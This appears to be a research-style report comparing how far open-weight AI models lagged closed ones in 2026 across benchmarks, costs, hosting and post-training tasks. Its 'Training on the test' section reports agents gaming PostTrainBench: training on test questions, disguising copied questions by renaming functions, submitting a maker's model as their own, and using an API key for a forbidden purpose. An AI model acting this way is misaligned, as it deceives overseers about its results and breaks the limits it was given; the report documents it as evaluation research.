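Ihle and colleagues published a broader comparison in late May 2026 that does not depend on CAISI. The best open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on its eight private benchmarks, but by only four to six months on its nine public ones.

Ihle and colleagues measured the lag at a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, which gave them about 110 usable measurements. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so they discarded a measurement if a missing model would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the gap. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it in a few cases where they found it too strict.

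A model's lag on a single test can vary quite a lot depending on the score threshold. If V4-Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 were counted, the model would pass some thresholds that closed models first crossed in November 2025, five months before its release, and others that Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro had crossed eight to nine months before it. Discussing this example, one of the researchers said V4-Pro had so far shortened the measured gap less than expected.

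The difference between public and private tests is consistent with open-weight developers training towards public benchmarks, or failing to remove all the leaked answers from their data. But the lag on private benchmarks may be exaggerated, because closed models would have an advantage if their owners had seen the problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles reach closed models through their owners' services, so the owners could in principle have seen them. Some of the public benchmark scores come from the developers themselves, including all those that mark open models' progress on Humanity's Last Exam.

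Ihle and colleagues suspect that open models trail closed ones by more on real work than on private tests, because the large closed labs have more customers to learn from and less reason to chase benchmark scores. They call this speculation. DeepSeek's internal test doesn't obviously support it. V4-Pro came within one task of Opus 4.5, a model about five months old, although the test's 30 tasks are too few to rule out a much longer lag.

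Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap hides which capabilities open models have matched. The spread of estimates for spring 2026 supports this.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using Artificial Analysis's index | V4-Pro | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, reasoning | 3–6 |
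| Epoch AI's index | Best open-weight models since January | 4 on average |
| Ihle and colleagues | Best open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro | About 8 |
| Ihle and colleagues | Best open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 |

The estimates also disagree about the trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk. Ihle and colleagues find that it was smallest around the release of R1 a month later and has grown since. In the autumn, attention moved to a narrower measure, the gap in scores on LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks. According to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead on LiveBench at about 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast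 the leaders were improving.

### When a host runs the model badly

Part of the lag on private tests may come from the outside hosts that run the open-weight models. METR, Ihle and Epoch AI all use such hosts to keep their test questions private. A bug at the host lowers the open-weight model's score, while the closed model runs on its owner's servers as intended.

DeepSeek changed the format in which V4-Pro requests tools, and designed the model to keep all of its earlier reasoning throughout a long task. A host that misreads the requests or drops the reasoning would make V4-Pro a worse agent, though it might still answer exam questions just as well. Some harnesses also return the results of commands as if the user had typed them, which can stop V4-Pro from keeping its reasoning. DeepSeek recommends switching off the thinking mode in such cases. On Terminal-Bench, V4-Pro scores 59.1% without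 thinking and 67.9% at its highest setting, so an unsuitable harness could lower its performance considerably.

The score of a model that solves 80% of a 500-task test can vary by nearly two points between runs by chance alone. Comparing several hosts helps, but a three-point loss at one of them could easily be mistaken for chance.

CAISI hosted V4-Pro itself and still found an eight-month lag, so bad hosting is unlikely to explain most of the lag on demanding tests. A lab cut off from closed models that runs its own copy, as CAISI did, would do well to test its installation on long agent tasks as well as exam questions.

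### The cost of a solved task

At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens. The best closed models cost about seven to nine times as much, at $25 for Opus 4.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5. The gap in cost per completed task may be smaller, because a weaker model may use more tokens or fail more often.

CAISI therefore compared the full cost of tasks that both V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini solved. It chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model that was neither much weaker than V4-Pro on public tests nor much more expensive per token. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. In September 2025, by contrast, NIST reported that a comparable US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best.

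For coding agents, the result depends heavily on the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed. An agent rereads its growing context at every step, so most of its input is cached. CAISI used a price of $0.0145 per million cached tokens for V4-Pro, while handyai listed $0.145 at launch. Either DeepSeek cut the price tenfold within about a week, or one of the two sources misplaced a decimal point.

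A hypothetical session with 9.5 million cached input tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $1.54 with GPT-5.4 mini. With V4-Pro, it would cost $1.36 at CAISI's price and $2.60 at handyai's.

CAISI's method also leaves out what a lab spends on failures, which is usually mostly people's time. Suppose V4-Pro saves $10 per task compared with a top closed model but fails on one more task in every five. If each failure takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, the extra failures cost an average of $10 per task, which cancels the saving. A lab cut off from closed models cannot buy the alternative anyway, so V4-Pro's low price helps it mainly by letting it run more agents and make more attempts on work it can check automatically.

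## Kimi K3 and the question of whether open models caught up, July to December 2026

By the summer of 2026, a lab cut off from closed models had better options than DeepSeek V4-Pro. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 did so well that people began to ask whether open-weight models had caught up. Open models were about one to four months behind the closed frontier on ordinary software tasks, and further behind on mathematics, cybersecurity and unfamiliar kinds of work. In November, a new Claude model pulled well ahead again.

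### Thirty-five tests

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for V4-Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 56 for Claude Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind by matching it with GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5, released a few days before GLM-5.2, scored 60 on the index.

K3 has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2. Fortune (2026) reported that its launch further narrowed the gap, as businesses were questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. According to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

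These counts depend on which tests Moonshot chose. Of the 35, twelve involve images, another twelve are agent tasks, eight are coding tests, and only three cover reasoning and knowledge. None covers cybersecurity, very long documents or demanding mathematics. Despite the tally against GPT-5.6 Sol, Moonshot wrote in a blog post, quoted in Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3*, that K3's "overall performance still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The coding tests matter most to a lab cut off from closed tools, and scaling01 accepts that K3's coding is comparable to that of the leading American models.

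### A lag of six weeks or five months

Artificial Analysis computes its index by running a fixed set of tests and taking a weighted average of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. When K3 came out, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. scaling01 thinks the index measures everyday usefulness well but general ability poorly.

K3 came third, after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored above Opus 4.8, released 49 days (1.6 months) earlier, and below Fable 5, released 37 days (1.2 months) earlier. scaling01 interpolates between the two to get a backward-looking lag of about 1.5 months. The lag is so short partly because two strong closed models happened to come out just before K3. Trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models give a lag of 2.9 months.

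The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks by item response theory, as CAISI's scale does. Its formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

*s* = σ(*αᵦ*(*Cₘ* − *Dᵦ*)), with σ as in CAISI's formula.

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability needed to score 50% on the benchmark, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all these values together to the available scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to choose how much each benchmark counts. A benchmark on which every strong model scores 95% does little to separate them. In Epoch's October 2025 table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scored 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150.

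scaling01 computed a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3, from results that Epoch and Moonshot had published. That put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The score is uncertain too, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's May table, that range runs roughly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released about seven and three months before K3.

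Some of the disagreement between the indexes comes from their scales. Gains on the Artificial Analysis index get harder near the top because no model can score more than 100. scaling01 therefore converted its scores with the logit, ln(*s*/(100 − *s*)), before fitting a line from one index to the other. On this scale, a rise from 80 to 90 counts twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. The conversion cut the average error by 37% and predicted an ECI of 158.3 for K3, which is about level with GPT-5.5 and would put K3 2.8 months behind.

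K3's preliminary ECI score was almost three points lower than the score predicted from its results on the Artificial Analysis index, and this shortfall accounts for most of the remaining difference in lag. The prediction had a wide margin of error, so the shortfall could be chance. But K3 was also clearly weak in one of the areas that Moonshot had left out. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

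Neither index measures exactly what a lab would lose if it were cut off from closed tools. K3's preliminary ECI came mostly from tests of mathematics, science questions, factual recall and chess puzzles. It included only two agent tests and no standard test of fixing code in a repository, so the five-month lag is weak evidence about coding. The Artificial Analysis index is closer to the lab's daily work, but developers can train for the kinds of tasks it contains. According to Interconnects, leading American labs pay enormous sums for new training environments, and the labs following them buy the same environments later at a steep discount. K3 may therefore do worse on unfamiliar kinds of agent tasks than its scores on familiar ones suggest.

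### What Epoch's averages measure

In October 2025, Epoch found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since the start of the year. The one-month difference could easily come from the choice of period rather than a growing lag, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months.

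The four-month average also depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It tested significance by repeatedly resampling its benchmark scores and recalculating the index, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

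K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months uses the stricter standard, so the comparable Epoch figure is six months. Even that comparison favours K3, because Epoch's average includes the weeks when open-weight models age without a better replacement, while K3's figure is for its release day. A fairer comparison is with Kimi K2.6 on its release day, 20 April. Epoch's May table places K2.6 between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were eight and five months old when K2.6 came out. By this measure, K3 probably narrowed the lag by a month or two.

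The gap in points also shrank. Epoch AI put the average gap at 8 points from January to May. Epoch AI later scored Fable 5 at 161.0, 5.5 points above K3's preliminary score.

Epoch AI has since estimated the lag on narrower skills. In September it found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to its list of work on open models. In October it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. Both lags are longer than K3's on either general index, as one might expect for skills that fewer public tests measure.

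### How long until an open-weight Mythos

To forecast the forward-looking lag, scaling01 chose Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, as the target and gave it an ECI of 161. A straight line through the leading Chinese models' scores reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. A line through only Moonshot's models reaches it on 23 December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months, and one through only Z.ai's reaches it on 31 December, a lag of 8.8 months.

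All of these dates depend on ECI scores continuing to rise in a straight line. They also depend on Mythos Preview's score, which scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index and puts between 158 and 166. At Moonshot's rate of improvement, 13.8 points a year, a true score of 166 would push the date back by more than four months. The earlier dates come from picking the two Chinese labs that had improved fastest, and some of that improvement may have been luck.

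Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones faster. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, scored models on four tests of long agent tasks: Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.5 had been out for 4.8 months when Kimi K2.6 passed it, and GPT-5.2 had been out for six months when GLM-5.2 passed it. On an older set of tests, an open-weight model had taken 8.5 months to match o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models need to catch up with the first closed model of each new era has been halving.

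That trend is based on only three eras, and it compares open models with the first model of each era, while closed models keep improving. When K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 in April, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7.

Other forecasters extrapolated the gap on the Artificial Analysis index to zero. scaling01's trend lines for the two countries cross in late 2027. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast a frontier open-weight model on 3 December 2026. The two forecasts use the same index but differ by about a year, so neither date deserves much confidence.

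### Software tasks alone

DeepSWE is probably the best public test of K3's progress as a coding agent. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source repositories in five languages. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so they should not appear in training data by accident. Each task has a hand-written check of how the program behaves, and agents work without internet access. The instructions are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code.

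Open-weight models scored far below closed models on the first leaderboard. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%, while Kimi K2.6 solved 24% and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved 8%. But DeepSeek had reported that V4-Pro was level with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

K3 solved about 68% of a revised version of the benchmark three months after K2.6 came out. If the two versions are equally hard, K3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a lag of 2.8 to 4.4 months. The versions may differ in difficulty, because the revised one grades only code that the agent has committed, and does so in a clean environment. Moonshot may also have trained K3 on similar tasks. Even so, nearly tripling K2.6's score in three months is hard to explain without a real improvement in coding.

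On routine jobs, people could reasonably have found K3 and Claude interchangeable. The Ruby on Rails team, which develops a framework for building web applications, ran 17 models through the same 21 coding tasks, three times each, and published the results on 2 September (Ruby on Rails, 2026). These are some of the scores, with the number of runs calculated from the percentage where Rails gave only the percentage.

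| Model | Runs solved, of 63 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 79% |
| **Open-weight** | | |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 90% |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48 | 76% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 | 65% |

K3 solved one run fewer than the leaders and the same number as Fable 5, which was five weeks older. Qwen3.8-27B's result may be more surprising, because it finished within two runs of Opus 4.8 with only 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of K3's size, and can run on a single large GPU. A lab cut off from closed models might use a model like this for simple jobs and keep its large servers for the rest.

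The Rails test cannot show how much better the leaders are on harder work. Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so it had almost no room to pull ahead. Differences of a few runs also mean little, since Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, scored four percentage points higher than GLM-5.3.

The gaps between models were larger on harder tests. Snorkel AI (2026) runs Senior SWE-Bench, which includes tasks where the agent must investigate a fault before fixing it. Two weeks after K3's launch, Snorkel AI described K3 as giving "last-gen performance at low cost". Claude Opus 5, by then the newest Claude model, solved 62.1% of the tasks to a basic standard, compared with roughly 44% for Opus 4.8. If K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, a lab that had to replace Opus 5 with K3 would have lost the ability to solve a sizeable share of these tasks, even though the two Claude models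 were only about two months apart.

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that they still prefer Fable 5 to K3 for their daily work, even though K3 may score higher on the firm's four-test composite. They attribute this partly to better products around Fable, such as Claude Code, and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work. A lab cut off from closed models can often run an open-weight model in a good harness, so the difference in products should matter less to it than the limits of the benchmarks.

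### Size, tokens and models kept back

scaling01 gives several reasons why the benchmarks flatter K3. One is its size. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the Opus and GPT models were similar in size to a 1.5-trillion-parameter model that Cursor had announced. scaling01 takes this to mean Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, in which case K3 needed almost twice as many parameters to beat Opus 4.8. The owners have not published these sizes, and scaling01 thinks GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are closer to three trillion.

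For a lab that only wants to use K3, the hardware it needs matters much more than how impressive its design is. GLM-5.3 needs about a quarter as much memory as K3 at the same precision and did as well as Opus 4.8 on the Rails tasks, so a lab with few GPUs might sensibly choose GLM-5.3 over K3.

scaling01 also thinks K3 needs more reasoning tokens than American models to reach the same result. Benchmarks that count only solved tasks hide this. Suppose K3 uses 50% more tokens than Claude and produces them at the same rate. A job that takes Claude an hour of writing and thinking would take K3 an hour and a half, and each server could complete a third fewer jobs. These are invented figures, but a lab could measure its own easily.

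The last objection is that closed labs have stronger models than they sell. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in July because of legal uncertainty over releases, and predicted that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 would end talk of open models catching up. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. By their estimate, the delay between Mythos and the public Fable 5 was at most 114 days.

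Unreleased models should not count towards what a lab loses when it is cut off, because nobody would have sold it access to them anyway. They are still relevant if the lab wants to know how far it is behind Anthropic or OpenAI, whose researchers may already be using them.

### The autumn's open-weight models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. All 2.8 trillion parameters can now be downloaded under the company's own licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The model is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. It is the same size as K3, so a lab that already runs K3 should be able to use much the same hardware. On Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks, it scored 61.2% against K3's 55.95%, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

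At launch, K3.1 Pro came closer to the top of the Artificial Analysis index than K3 had. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. scaling01's prediction therefore failed on this index, because an open-weight model passed Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra after both had come out. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the launch also brought allegations about paid influencers, which are a reason to rely more on independent tests than on online enthusiasm.

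Other open-weight models improved as well. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists DeepSWE scores of 74.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 68% for K3, 61% for GLM-5.3, 51% for Qwen3.8 Max and 44% for GLM-5.2. Reflection, an American company, reports 43.3% for its own model, Beam. It marks missing figures as "not reported", so the rivals' scores probably come from their makers, who may have tested under different conditions. The table may also contain a mistake, because it gives GLM-5.3 and K3 exactly the same scores on a separate test of code comprehension as on DeepSWE.

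V4.1 Flash's DeepSWE result would be extraordinary if it reflected general coding ability, because DeepSeek's much larger V4-Pro had solved 8% of the benchmark's first version half a year earlier. *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models, lists scores of 33 for V4.1 Flash and 46 for K3.1 Pro on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, which uses newer and harder tests. Other subjects could explain part of that 13-point gap, because most of the nine tests are not about software. But it would be unwise to choose V4.1 Flash over K3.1 Pro based on DeepSWE alone.

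On the same version of the index, GLM-5.3 scores 32, France's Mistral Large 4 26, Qwen3.8-27B 20 and Beam 18. Qwen3.8 Max is not listed, and it is unclear whether labs can download it. The best American open-weight model in the comparison, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scores 31. A lab that cannot or will not use Chinese models therefore gives up 15 points, in addition to whatever it lost with its closed agent.

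Beam needs less than a quarter of K3's computation per token, because it uses 23 billion parameters for each token and K3 uses 104 billion. Reflection also penalised unnecessarily long answers during training. A lab could run several Beam agents with the computation needed for one K3 agent, which helps on easy tasks whose results can be checked automatically, though Beam solved far fewer of the DeepSWE tasks than K3.

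### Fable 5.2 and the gap in December

Anthropic published its results for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after the deadline Moonshot had set for K3.1 Pro's weights. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65. K3.1 Pro's score of 46 appears to be on the same scale, because Meta's Muse Wonder, which had trailed K3.1 Pro in October, scored 44 that month. The gap between the open-weight leader and the best closed model had grown from 3 points in October to 19.

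The increase from 3 points to 19 overstates what Fable 5.2 contributed. Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests between the two comparisons, and K3.1 Pro's own score fell from 55 to 46. Harder tests can spread models' scores apart even if the models haven't changed. Without a score for Opus 5.5 on the new version, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the switch. But Fable 5.2's lead is so large that the closed frontier almost certainly did pull ahead again. When Dborin's date of 3 December passed, Fable 5.2 was still far ahead of K3.1 Pro.

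The backward-looking lag has changed less than the scores. K3.1 Pro was behind only Opus 5.5 in October, so closed models first passed its level when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. As of early December, the lag on this index is therefore two to three months, and it will grow until a better open-weight model appears. Fable 5.2 mainly affects the forward-looking lag, because open-weight developers now have a much higher score to reach.

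OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, too late for the Rails, Senior SWE-Bench and October index comparisons. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was slightly behind K3.1 Pro on the October index, but that is weak evidence of how the newer model compares.

Outside software, closed models kept a clear lead even over open-weight models that looked competitive as coders. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of its attempts, Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, GLM-5.3 passed 0.4% and K3 passed none. The high threshold turns many near misses into failures, so the open-weight models may be better at tax work than their pass rates suggest. But K3's near-tie with Claude on the Rails tasks clearly didn't carry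 over to tax work.

A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is that open models lagged closed ones by two to four months on software tasks with clear instructions and a good automatic check. This estimate rests on the Artificial Analysis index for K3.1 Pro and on DeepSWE for K3, and developers may have trained their models towards both benchmarks. On harder or less familiar engineering, a lag of five to eight months seems more likely, given K3's preliminary ECI, Epoch's result for cybersecurity and CAISI's earlier finding for V4-Pro. The second range relies more on judgement, because none of those three sources measures K3.1 Pro on long software tasks.

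## Post-training, kernels and data analysis: open and closed agents on research tasks

Besides fixing bugs, researchers at an AI lab prepare training data, choose training methods, run experiments and interpret the results. An open-weight agent that comes close to Claude on software tasks could still be much worse at this other work.

In early 2025, open models seemed to lag further behind closed ones on research tasks than on agent tasks in general. On the machine learning problems of RE-Bench, METR found that DeepSeek-R1 did only about as well as GPT-4o, which was eight months older. On METR's broader set of agent tasks, R1 slightly outperformed o1-preview, which was only four months older. METR put less effort into tuning the agent for RE-Bench, which may explain some of the difference. Given 16 hours per problem, R1 matched a human expert at the 28th percentile, and METR thought it was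 unlikely to speed up AI research significantly.

### Ten hours on one GPU

The best later evidence comes from post-training. A newly pretrained language model, called a base model, mostly continues the text it is given. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, through imitation of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or reinforcement learning.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a small-scale version of this job. An agent has ten hours on a single H100 GPU to raise the score of one of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on one of seven tests. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, science questions, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agent can use the internet but gets no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring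 code or hand in a different model.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions, and began training on 203,000 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours. The job timed out after almost six hours. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, then found a missing file that had stopped the trained model from loading. After one more round of training, the score had risen from 0% to 37%, and the agent's tokens had cost $4.62.

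To combine the seven tests, Rank and colleagues weight each by 1/(*Iᵢ* − *Bᵢ*), where *Bᵢ* is the base models' average score on test *i* and *Iᵢ* is the average for the versions that their makers post-trained. If the agent's models score *sᵢ*, then

(*S* − *S*_B) / (*S*_I − *S*_B) = average over the tests of (*sᵢ* − *Bᵢ*) / (*Iᵢ* − *Bᵢ*),

where *S*, *S*_B and *S*_I are the combined scores of the agent's models, the base models and the makers' versions. The right-hand side is the average share of the makers' improvement that the agent achieved. The last column below gives this share for some of the results from March 2026.

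| Agent | Harness | Score | Share of makers' improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Makers' own post-training* | – | 51.1 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 20.2 | 29% |
| *Base models shown worked examples* | – | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenCode | 17.3 | 22% |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | OpenCode | 13.9 | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | OpenCode | 10.3 | 6% |
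| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 9.9 | 6% |
| *Base models* | – | 7.5 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | OpenCode | 7.2 | −1% |

GLM-5 came out in February 2026, and several closed models from November 2025 beat it, so it lagged by roughly three months. The lags on software tasks that spring were at least as long.

The scores were so low, though, that we can infer little from them about research skill. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily just by fixing the format. GLM-5 had up to ten hours to train each model and still did worse than simply putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The function-calling test, which is largely about format, accounts for more than two fifths of the gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6.

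The harness also affects scores here. All the open-weight models in the table ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 in OpenCode, below GLM-5. But Opus 4.5 did equally well in OpenCode and Claude Code, so it is hard to guess how much GLM-5 would have gained from a better harness.

Because this work also needs GPUs, open-weight models' low token prices save less on it than on ordinary coding. A full set of 28 runs cost about $170 in tokens with GLM-5 and $600 to $750 with Opus 4.6. The GPUs cost up to $840 with either model, and a failed run wastes the GPU time.

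### Training on the test

Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the runs and gave any agent caught cheating the base model's score. The auditor flagged 23 violations in one group of agents, some by open models and some by closed ones. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorise them. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the maker's finished version of Qwen3-1.7B instead of a model it had trained.

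Claude Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied programming questions into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max acknowledged early on that it could use an OpenAI access key only for scoring, but several hours later it used the key to generate training data, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context.

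A lab would therefore have to supervise its agent even if it kept Claude. With an open or closed agent, someone has to check that a better score reflects a better model, and this checking limits how much time the agent saves.

### Writing and health advice

Open-weight agents improved quickly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports PostTrainBench scores of 29.5 for GLM-5.2 and 27.8 for GPT-5.5, which was about seven weeks older.

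A later version of the benchmark, 1.2, leaves out function calling. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on this version using only one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. In the table of its results below, one column averages the four tests that have exact answers or automatic checks (two in mathematics, one in science and one in programming). A judge model grades the other two tests, creative writing and health advice.

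| Agent | Overall | Four exact tests | Writing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maker's own post-training* | 61.2 | 67.3 | 86.8 | 52.7 |
| **Closed** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 93.7 | 53.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.8 | 59.1 | 89.3 | 43.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Locus | 50.2 | 57.7 | 86.8 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 85.2 | 57.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 85.7 | 35.0 |
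| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 39.9 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.4 | 52.5 | 54.3 | 23.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.0 | 55.3 | 38.9 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 36.6 | 51.6 | 38.5 | 23.6 |
| *Base model* | 15.5 | 23.8 | 3.4 | 13.4 |

Kimi K3 finished seven points behind Fable 5, although it solved the same number of the Ruby on Rails team's coding tasks. The whole deficit comes from the writing and health advice tests. On the four exact tests, using the benchmark's own weights, K3 was very slightly ahead. Writing and health advice also account for about four fifths of K3's deficit against Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

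It makes sense that open-weight agents would struggle most on these two. An agent training a model for mathematics can look for problems with known answers and check the model's answers against them. To improve a model's stories, the agent has to work out what makes a story good, then find or write suitable examples. Closed models may be better at judging or writing those examples.

Writing scores are also very noisy. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 three times on the writing task and got 26, 37 and 53. Opus 5 scored 42 in Claude Code and 87 in a harness called Locus. Its programming score in Claude Code exactly matched the base model's, which suggests it submitted nothing usable or the auditor caught it cheating. Writing and programming together account for nearly all of the ten-point difference between the two harnesses.

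Fable 5 came out on 9 June with a higher overall score than any of these open-weight models. Zheng and colleagues took the leaderboard's scores on 5 November, so these open-weight models were about five months behind by then, or more if an earlier closed model had also outscored them. Their comparison doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might shorten the lag. In Raschka's general comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

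### Teaching GLM-5.3 to train models

Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on records of agents training other models. They turned 350 existing benchmarks into tasks like those in PostTrainBench and collected one successful run for each. A successful run had to pass the benchmark's checks for cheating and achieve more than half of the maker's improvement.

Even successful runs contain mistakes. In one, an agent waited for an evaluation without checking that it had started. In another, it mixed its training data in different proportions from those it had chosen. Zheng and colleagues therefore had GLM-5.3 grade some 90,000 decisions, checking whether the agent had analysed the situation correctly, made a sensible choice and carried it out properly. About 8% had problems. Two human reviewers checked the grades for a sample of 400 decisions, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements.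 They accepted 97.5% of the grades.

The fine-tuning minimises

−Σ *mₜ* log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₍<*t*₎),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to token *xₜ* after reading everything before it. The factor *mₜ* is 1 for tokens in messages whose decisions all passed and 0 for the rest. The model still reads the bad decisions, so it can see what the agent was reacting to later on, but it doesn't learn to imitate them.

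Fine-tuning on all the agents' messages raised GLM-5.3's overall score from 36.6 to 45.6, and leaving out the bad decisions raised it to 48.2. The second version beat Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 and finished 5.4 points behind Fable 5.1, closing about two thirds of the original gap. On the four exact tests it averaged 58.5, almost the same as Fable 5.1. Its health score doubled to 50, but its writing score rose only to 49.5, still far below the leaders.

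The training data included material related to HumanEval, the programming test. This could have inflated the result, but only slightly, since programming contributed just half a point of the 11.7-point gain. Luck is also unlikely to explain most of the gain. Taking the original GLM-5.3's best score from three runs on every test would give it only about 40 overall.

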